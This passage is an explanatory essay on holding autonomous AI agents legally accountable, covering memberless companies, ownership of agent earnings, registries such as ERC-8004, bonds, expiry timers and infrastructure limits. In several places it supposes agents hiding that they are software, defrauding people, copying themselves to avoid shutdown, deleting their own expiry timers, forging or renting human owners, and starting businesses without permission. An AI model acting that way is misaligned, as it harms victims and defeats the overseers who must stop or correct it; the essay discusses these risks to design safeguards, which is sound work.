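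Bayern's practical argument is stronger. A court would probably not hear about the company until it had been doing business for some time. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company and sue. It is hard to say what wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if the court dissolves the company. Dissolution wouldn't end the company immediately, since it could still own property and defend lawsuits while somebody wound up its affairs.

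Fagan finds support for Bayern in the act's wording but considers it uncertain whether such a company could lawfully last beyond 90 days. No court appears to have decided the point. An operating agreement can't remove a court's power to dissolve an LLC for fraud or illegality, but the act relies on members to apply for such an order, and this company would have no members. State officials could still dissolve it for failing to pay fees or file reports, but a program could easily do both on time.

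### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), UCLA law professor LoPucki warns that companies without human controllers would make AI much more dangerous. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, because a program cannot be arrested and does not fear prison. A company would give the program a name to trade under and hide that it was software. If one state banned these companies, they could move to another, and states that compete for registration fees would have little reason to turn them away.

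LoPucki also says that American states can't tell who controls the companies they register. This is the best-supported part of the warning. A 2021 law required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

The prediction about crime is less certain. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can defraud people without a company, and human criminals already use anonymous companies. A company would give the agent easier access to banks and ordinary suppliers, but it would also give victims someone to sue and an address for legal papers. It would not protect a careless founder, because, as Bayern points out, an LLC shields its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own wrongs. In the California example, forming an LLC would not have excused the launcher for destroying the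 keys.

### Wyoming's DAO law

Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as LLCs since July 2021. The original law let a DAO choose to be "algorithmically managed", with smart contracts making its decisions, if the contracts could be updated. Amendments in 2022 appear to have narrowed this option by giving management to the members, alone or together with smart contracts. Under that wording, it would be hard to argue that a Wyoming DAO can have no members. The requirement that contracts be updatable would also exclude a project built only from immutable contracts, like Tornado Cash's pools.

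A DAO registered in Wyoming must keep a registered agent there, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. If the Ooki DAO had been registered in Wyoming, the CFTC would not have needed to serve it through a chat box. But the agent only passes on the papers and has no power to stop the DAO's software.

The law also dissolves a DAO that approves no proposals and takes no actions for a year, but an abandoned agent that made a trade every hour might never count as inactive. Even if the state dissolved the company, its program could keep running. Registration is voluntary, so the law doesn't cover people who stay hidden by not registering.

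### Who owns what the agent earns

Without a company, an agent can't own anything. Mondaq's commentary on agentic wallets states that no US statute treats an AI system as a legal actor, so it can manage assets but not own them. The money in an agent's wallet belongs to a person or company, or to nobody. Fagan uses old rules of property law to determine which.

Under the rule of accession, new property belongs to whoever owns the thing it came from. The owner of a cow owns its calf, and the owner of a deposit owns the interest. By the same reasoning, if a launcher puts $50,000 in an agent's wallet and the agent earns another $20,000 by trading, the launcher owns all $70,000. Fagan would apply the rule to new agents too. In his example, a company's AI sets up a second business without permission and sells software based on the company's unfiled inventions. He would give that business to the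 company, because people would invest less in useful agents if they lost what the agents produced.

Ownership can end through abandonment, but courts generally look for evidence that the owner meant to give the property up. Someone who has lost a private key and is still looking for it hasn't abandoned the coins, but someone who destroys every copy of the key and announces that the agent now belongs to nobody probably has.

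Under the rule of first possession, property without an owner, such as a wild animal, goes to the first person who takes control of it. Fagan would apply it to an agent that runs on a cloud server and can't be traced to its creator, and would accept decrypted access to the program as proof of capture. He would not give the agent to the cloud company just for hosting it, because the company doesn't control it and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. But if the agent were on a firm's own servers, which no outsider could reach, he would give it to the firm, because it almost certainly came from inside.

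A rule like this would reward strangers for breaking into computers, which US law currently makes a crime. Fagan acknowledges this and says legislators could change the law. The agent's debts are a harder problem. Suppose an agent holds $30,000, decrypting it would cost $5,000, and its victims are owed $80,000. If the finder had to take on those debts, they would lose $55,000, so nobody would capture the agent without a larger reward. If the debts didn't pass to the finder, the finder would make $25,000 and the victims would get nothing. The law of salvage at sea suggests a better rule, under which the finder gets a reward and the rest goes to people with a claim.

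Some ownerless property passes to the state through escheat, as when someone dies without a will or heirs. Unclaimed-property laws also require banks and other companies to hand over accounts whose owners have not been in contact for a set period, often three to five years, and the state holds the money for the owner. Unlike forfeiture, neither process requires a crime. California amended its law in 2025 to cover cryptocurrency left with companies such as exchanges. But unclaimed-property laws work through the company holding the property, and no company holds coins whose key only the agent has.

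Fagan opposes making the government the default owner of untraceable agents. He argues that the government wouldn't control an agent until somebody had secured it, and that its claim would discourage everyone else from trying. He prefers bounties, which public agencies could also compete to win. His objection is convincing for a wallet nobody can open, but less so when an exchange holds the coins, because the exchange can transfer them to the government.

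### Claiming money when nobody has the key

A victim usually can't sue the agent itself. Michalski's *How to Sue a Robot* (2018) explains that the law treats robots as property, so an injured person has to sue somebody else. In 2014 Bayern suggested that courts could let people sue an autonomous system directly if there was a way to enforce the judgment, for example by entering its computer and seizing its private keys. Seizing the keys would not work if they were sealed inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

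Some stablecoins are easier to recover than ether because their issuers, including Tether, can cancel frozen tokens and issue replacements to a different address. Suppose an agent's wallet holds $60,000 in such a stablecoin, and the agent has defrauded one person of $40,000 and another of $80,000. A court with power over the issuer could order replacement tokens for both victims. Dividing the $60,000 in proportion to their losses would give them $20,000 and $40,000.

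The ether would stay where it was unless the agent later sent it to an exchange. The victims could then ask the exchange to hand it over. If no copy of the key survived, they would have to seek payment from the launcher's other assets.

### Giving the agent a limited legal status

Lawmakers could also create a defendant by giving agents a few of the legal powers and duties of a company. Qu and colleagues describe a status that would let courts hear claims against an agent, fine it and order it to stop, and could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They justify this by victims' need for a defendant that has money and will still exist when the case ends, rather than by any moral claim of the agent.

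The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Many AI and legal experts objected, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

The main objection is that the agent's status could shield the people behind it. Someone could launch a risky agent with a $10,000 bond, collect its profits, and leave the agent liable for any damage. If the agent caused an $80,000 loss and had no other money, the victim would recover only $10,000. Companies with little capital create the same problem, but an agent would be cheaper to set up and could copy itself.

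Qu and colleagues reply that the new duties should attach to the agent's assets, so that authorities could freeze or seize its funds. They would keep people who substantially helped to deploy the agent or profited from it liable for the rest, especially when those people had left out safeguards the law required. In the example, the victim could collect the $10,000 and claim the other $70,000 from the launcher.

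This answers the objection when the launcher can be found. Otherwise the victim depends on the bond, which someone who launches an agent anonymously is unlikely to post. Much also depends on who counts as having helped. It is reasonable to hold a hosting company liable if it ignored repeated warnings, but not if it rented out an ordinary server without knowing its purpose.

### State bans on AI personhood

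Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI and several other things, including land, bodies of water and plants.

Neither ban assigns responsibility for harm, so ordinary negligence and product liability rules still apply. A separate Utah law from 2024 bars businesses from defending against consumer protection claims by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. It resembles California's AB 316 but covers fewer kinds of cases.

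Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and attribute whatever they produced to the people or organizations responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. The owner or user who directed the AI would be responsible for harm, while developers could be liable for defects. Owners would also have to supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. These rules would settle many disputes about an agent's earnings, but if nobody could find the person who launched the agent, a victim still couldn't reach the person legally responsible.

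The Idaho and Utah bans probably wouldn't prevent Bayern's memberless company, because the company would be the legal person and the software would only make its decisions. Both states have adopted versions of the uniform act he relies on. Ohio's bill comes closer to blocking it, since it would bar an AI system from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. A founder could still try to avoid that ban by forming the company in another state.

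## Registries and "know your agent" rules: proposals to keep a person attached to every agent

Company and property law determine who is responsible for an agent after something goes wrong. Regulators and developers have also started to ask whether they could attach a person to every agent before it starts. Michael Selig, chair of the CFTC, which sued the Ooki DAO, raised the question at a forum in Washington on 28 October 2026. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports his example of a household appliance that stakes ether (locks up coins to help secure the Ethereum blockchain) and spends the rewards on groceries.

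Selig said the current rules assume that regulators can identify everyone in a market and each participant's role. He asked whether the developer of software that finds and makes trades for a user has to register with the CFTC, and who is responsible if the software gets out of control. He also asked how regulators could tell whose trades they were looking at. "Know your customer" rules require banks and brokers to check who their customers are, and Selig wondered whether markets need an equivalent for agents.

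In his speech, the CFTC's Selig suggested looking at what the software does, who controls the transactions, and the economic relationship involved. He did not propose a rule, and according to *Kriptoda yapay zeka işlemlerini kim denetleyecek?*, a Turkish news article about the speech, he announced no new duty or timetable and said the views were his own. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* adds that he asked the industry for feedback.

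Selig's criteria resemble the FATF's test of "control or sufficient influence", and they would easily identify Ayrey or Pash. But Selig was mainly discussing agents that trade for a user, where there is a customer to find. If the launcher has given up control and nobody receives the earnings, two of his three criteria identify no one.

The CFTC proposed a rule for prediction markets on 3 December. The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026) describes protections for retail traders and doesn't mention AI agents, but one part of the rule could still affect them. Prediction markets let people trade without a broker, and the CFTC sees gaps in the money-laundering checks on such trading. Closing those gaps might make it harder for an agent with no named customer to open an account on a prediction market, but it wouldn't affect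 agents that trade through smart contracts.

### What ERC-8004 records

Developers already have a public registry for agents through ERC-8004, a technical standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains that went live on 29 January 2026. It is meant to help agents decide whether to deal with unfamiliar agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, each a smart contract that developers deploy once on each blockchain.

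The identity registry gives each agent a number and a unique token, which the holder can transfer to another wallet. The token can point to a file, usually stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and lists its services, but the registrant can leave this pointer blank. The registry also records a wallet for payments, which is initially the owner's. Changing it requires a signed message from the new wallet to prove that its holder agrees.

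The reputation registry accepts ratings of an agent from any wallet except those of the agent's owner and authorized operators. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but the record stays visible. They can attach proof that they paid the agent for something, though the standard doesn't require it.

The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator might repeat a task after putting down a deposit, or supply an attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE). Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of this registry on the blockchains they studied.

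None of these registries requires a person's name. Anyone with a wallet and enough money for the transaction fee can register an agent, so an agent that holds its own private key could register itself. The registered owner is whoever holds the token. Selling the token changes the registered owner but doesn't give the buyer a login to the agent's server, so the registered owner may be unable to stop the agent.

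*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should go beyond a name or wallet address and also link the operator, the software version, the wallet's authority, the tasks the agent may perform, and evidence of its past behaviour. A registry entry with these details would be much more useful to a court, provided somebody had verified the operator's identity.

### How people have used it

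Xiong and colleagues collected every event up to 13 May 2026 from the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, the three blockchains with the most activity. They also downloaded the files that the entries pointed to. The three blockchains had 173,473 registrations by that date.

Most entries did not lead to a usable agent. On Ethereum, 53 per cent had no pointer to a file, compared with 37 per cent on Base and 9 per cent on BNB Smart Chain. Only 3 per cent of entries on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file listing at least one service. These made up roughly 12,000 entries, or 7 per cent of the total. The number of working agents could be lower, because registrants report their own services, or higher, because a running agent can have an incomplete entry.

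The wallet that first receives an entry may belong to someone who never ran the agent. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 entries and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. On Ethereum, 1 per cent of wallets held 58.5 per cent of entries. An investigator might find a distributor or bulk registrant who may know little about the agent.

The ratings were easy to manipulate because the registry sets almost no limits on scores. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, one more rating of (n + 1)τ − nm moves the average to τ. For example, an agent with nine ratings averaging 90 drops to zero after a single rating of −810. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. The median cost of manipulating a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other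 two blockchains.

The standard's designers had warned against averaging every rating, and expected other services to work out which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet. Based on coordinated behaviour, they flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base as probable fakes, though a few of these may be honest. Without ratings from the flagged reviewers, 86.8 per cent of the rated agents on Base would have had no valid ratings.

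The registry has kept growing. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey, counts 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. The three blockchains in the earlier study accounted for 455,748 of these, more than two and a half times as many as in May. The survey attributes some of the registration pattern to people who probably use many wallets to collect free tokens. Because registration is so cheap, the growth is a poor measure of how many agents have someone responsible behind them.

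### Registration tied to a verified person

A government could require a verified person behind every registry entry. Whoever launched an agent would show an identity document to an approved company, which would confirm to the registry that it knew who they were. The public entry would name only the company, which would identify the launcher if a court ordered it to. With such a record, Shambaugh might have needed one court order, instead of a chain of subpoenas, to identify MJ Rathbun's operator.

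A launcher who doesn't want to cooperate can leave the agent unregistered. They can also register it properly and sell the token a week later, although an identity check at each transfer would deal with that. Paying somebody else to register is harder to prevent. If a person with no savings lends their name for $100, a victim could sue that person, but they couldn't pay damages or stop the agent.

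A truthful registry entry identifies someone to hold accountable for an agent, but it doesn't ensure that this person can stop it. To check that, the registry could require the registered person to stop the agent once a year while the host confirms that the program has stopped.

If a registry required each new agent's entry to name the agent that created it, investigators could trace even a distant copy to whoever launched the original. But an agent copying itself to avoid being shut down would have no reason to register the copies.

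### Duties on hosts and wallet providers

People who don't want to register their agents have a reason to do so only if unregistered agents can't get what they need. A law could therefore forbid hosting companies, model providers and exchanges from serving unregistered agents. An authority would rely on the same companies to shut an agent down, but under this law they would refuse service before any harm occurred, without waiting for an order.

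A host would often struggle to recognize an agent, because from the outside it looks like other programs that send and receive data, such as a website or a backup tool, and whoever launched it has no reason to mention what it is. Checking the identity of every paying customer would be more reliable, but it would burden millions of people who only want a website.

Duties on wallet providers would be weaker still. Some companies keep private keys for their customers and could refuse an unregistered agent. But free software can generate a private key on any computer, and a wallet made this way has no provider to regulate.

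Stablecoin issuers could block transfers to any address without a credential from the registry, which would affect even an agent sealed inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). But issuers can't tell an agent's address from a person's, so everyone who wanted to hold the token would need a credential, and people would have to go through an identity check meant for agents.

An uncooperative launcher could still run an open-weight model at home and give the agent ether, or rent a machine in a country without these duties. Both take more effort than renting an ordinary server, so the duties would probably stop many careless launchers and some determined ones. MJ Rathbun's operator, for instance, relied on commercial models and a GitHub account, and would have had to register, replace both, or lie.

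### A bond at launch

A bond is money the launcher deposits before the agent starts. It pays victims if the agent causes harm, and otherwise goes back to the launcher once the agent has shut down. Unlike the other proposals, it could work without identifying the launcher, because a smart contract can hold a deposit from an anonymous wallet.

The refund would give launchers a reason to clean up. Suppose a host requires a $2,000 deposit to run an agent. A launcher who loses interest after three months could get the $2,000 back by shutting the agent down. A launcher who has destroyed the keys can't shut it down and loses the deposit. But someone who wants an unstoppable agent and is ready to put $50,000 into its wallet might well accept that loss.

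A court or an arbitrator would also need the power to release the deposit, because a smart contract can't judge whether an agent lied to a customer. An anonymous launcher could pose as a victim and claim the deposit back before the real victims did. An agent could also copy itself, and twenty copies sharing one $2,000 bond would have only $100 of cover each.

### A lifetime that runs out

In a 2024 essay, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed an early version of an expiry rule: agents should have a standard way to wind down after a set time or number of actions. Under such a rule, an agent stops unless a person renews it. This suits cases in which the launcher has died or lost interest, because nobody has to notice the agent, identify its owner or get a court order. With a six-month limit, an agent whose launcher left at a random moment would run for about three more months on average,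 however much money it had.

How well the rule works depends on where the timer is. If it is in the agent's own software, the launcher can delete it before launch, and an agent that can edit its own files might delete it later. A timer in the sealed code of a TEE, the same hardware that makes an agent hard to stop, is more secure because the launcher can't remove it after launch and outsiders can check that it is there.

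The host could also apply the limit by ending each rental after six months unless the customer renewed it. Payment alone could not count as renewal, since an agent with a wallet can pay. The host would have to confirm that a person had asked to renew, which would again require an identity check. None of this would affect someone who writes software without a timer and runs it at home.

Expiry dates would also stop agents that somebody still needs. An owner might miss the renewal because they were in hospital, while still relying on the agent to pay their bills. If the agent held the only copy of its wallet key, deleting the agent would leave nobody able to access the money. It would be safer to suspend the agent for a while before deleting it, and to name someone who could take over its assets.

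### An owner and an heir

*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, by Hu and Fangting, describes a fictional standard, ERC-42424, under which every agent has an owner and an heir, so that an owner's death doesn't leave the agent without one. Hu and Fangting use the standard to explore how people and agents might get around such a rule.

The attacks start with false reports of death. A blockchain can't observe a death, so a contract has to rely on reports from people. If it accepts a false one, control passes to the heir while the owner is still alive. The heir has an obvious motive to make a false report, as does anyone who has stolen the heir's key.

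A waiting period would let a living owner object to a false report of death. For example, the contract could wait 30 days after a report and cancel the transfer if the owner signs a message, but an attacker could time the report for when the owner was travelling or ill. A one-year wait would be safer for the owner, but after a real death it would leave the agent with no one in charge for that year. Requiring several witnesses would make a false report harder, though the witnesses might be friends of the attacker or several wallets belonging to one person.

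In another attack, an agent obtains a fake human owner. The record names an owner, as the standard requires, but that person doesn't control the agent. An agent might forge an identity, or pay a real person to lend theirs and sign whatever it sends them. The second method is harder to detect because the person exists and has agreed to be the owner, so the identity check would be accurate.

A fictional standard can't provide evidence of how often such attacks would succeed. But agents can already hire people through RentaHuman, and fake reviewers have flooded ERC-8004, where an identity costs less than a cent. The fake owner is a useful test for real proposals. A registry that checks only whether the owner is human would pass this agent. A registry that required the owner to stop the agent without warning might catch it, because an owner who only signs what the agent sends them probably couldn't.

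### Rules built into the infrastructure

All these proposals depend at some point on the honesty of whoever launches the agent. Hu and Rong want to rely on it less, so they argue for building limits into the infrastructure that agents use. For example, a computing market could refuse to start any program without an expiry date, or a wallet contract could cap what an agent spends in a day, a limit that Freysa's wallet lacked.

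The case for this approach is strongest for ownerless agents, because the limit applies whether or not anyone can find the person who launched the agent, and it takes effect before harm occurs. It also covers agents that a known person launched but cannot stop.

However, whoever writes the limit governs everyone who uses the infrastructure, including people who never agreed to it. A software rule also applies automatically, with no official who might notice an unusual case. Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions for such rules: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination.

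**Legitimacy** concerns who had the right to make the rule. If a DAO ran the computing market, a vote of its token holders would give an expiry rule little legitimacy, because the agents' customers and victims may hold no tokens.

**Contestability** means that people can challenge a decision and get it changed. If the market mistook someone's ordinary program for an agent, that person would need a place to appeal and an answer before losing their data.

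Transparency is easier to achieve on a blockchain, where anyone can read a contract's code. But most people can't understand code, and it seldom includes the reasons for a rule. If a market used a secret scoring system to decide which programs were agents, publishing the contract would reveal very little.

**Non-domination** comes from republican political philosophy, in which a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that power is never used. A stablecoin issuer that could freeze any agent's balance without giving reasons would violate non-domination, even if it behaved carefully.

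The last condition is hard to combine with contestability. Mistakes can be corrected only if someone can override the rule, and that person then has power over everyone it covers. An immutable rule gives nobody this power, but it leaves the victims of its mistakes without recourse. A compromise would be to require several independent bodies to agree to each override and publish their reasons. That would be slower, which matters if an agent is emptying people's accounts.

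### Privacy, exclusion and central control

Identity checks reduce privacy more on a blockchain, where payments are public, than at a bank. A registry that linked names to wallets would create the kind of exposure that Almeida used Tornado Cash to avoid. The risk is lower if the company that checks identities keeps the names private, but a thief who broke into its database would get all of them.

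These rules would burden some people more than others. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. None of them could register an agent or, if issuers checked everybody, hold a stablecoin. Fees would also deter small developers more than large companies. A $200 identity check and a $2,000 deposit are trivial for a company but might stop a student from trying an idea, and they would not deter a fraudster who expected to steal $80,000.

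A registry that every host has to consult would also let whoever runs it shut down an agent without a court hearing, by removing its entry. A government could use this power against an agent that helps journalists collect documents as easily as against one that cheats customers. Several competing registries would spread the power, but people launching agents could then choose the one with the weakest checks. LoPucki makes the same complaint about American states that compete for company registrations.

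Limiting the duties to riskier agents would reduce all these burdens. Registration might apply only to agents that hold more than $10,000 or can rent their own machines. This would exempt most hobby projects, but someone launching an agent could stay under the $10,000 limit by dividing $50,000 among ten wallets. The registry would need to know who was behind the wallets to add up their balances.
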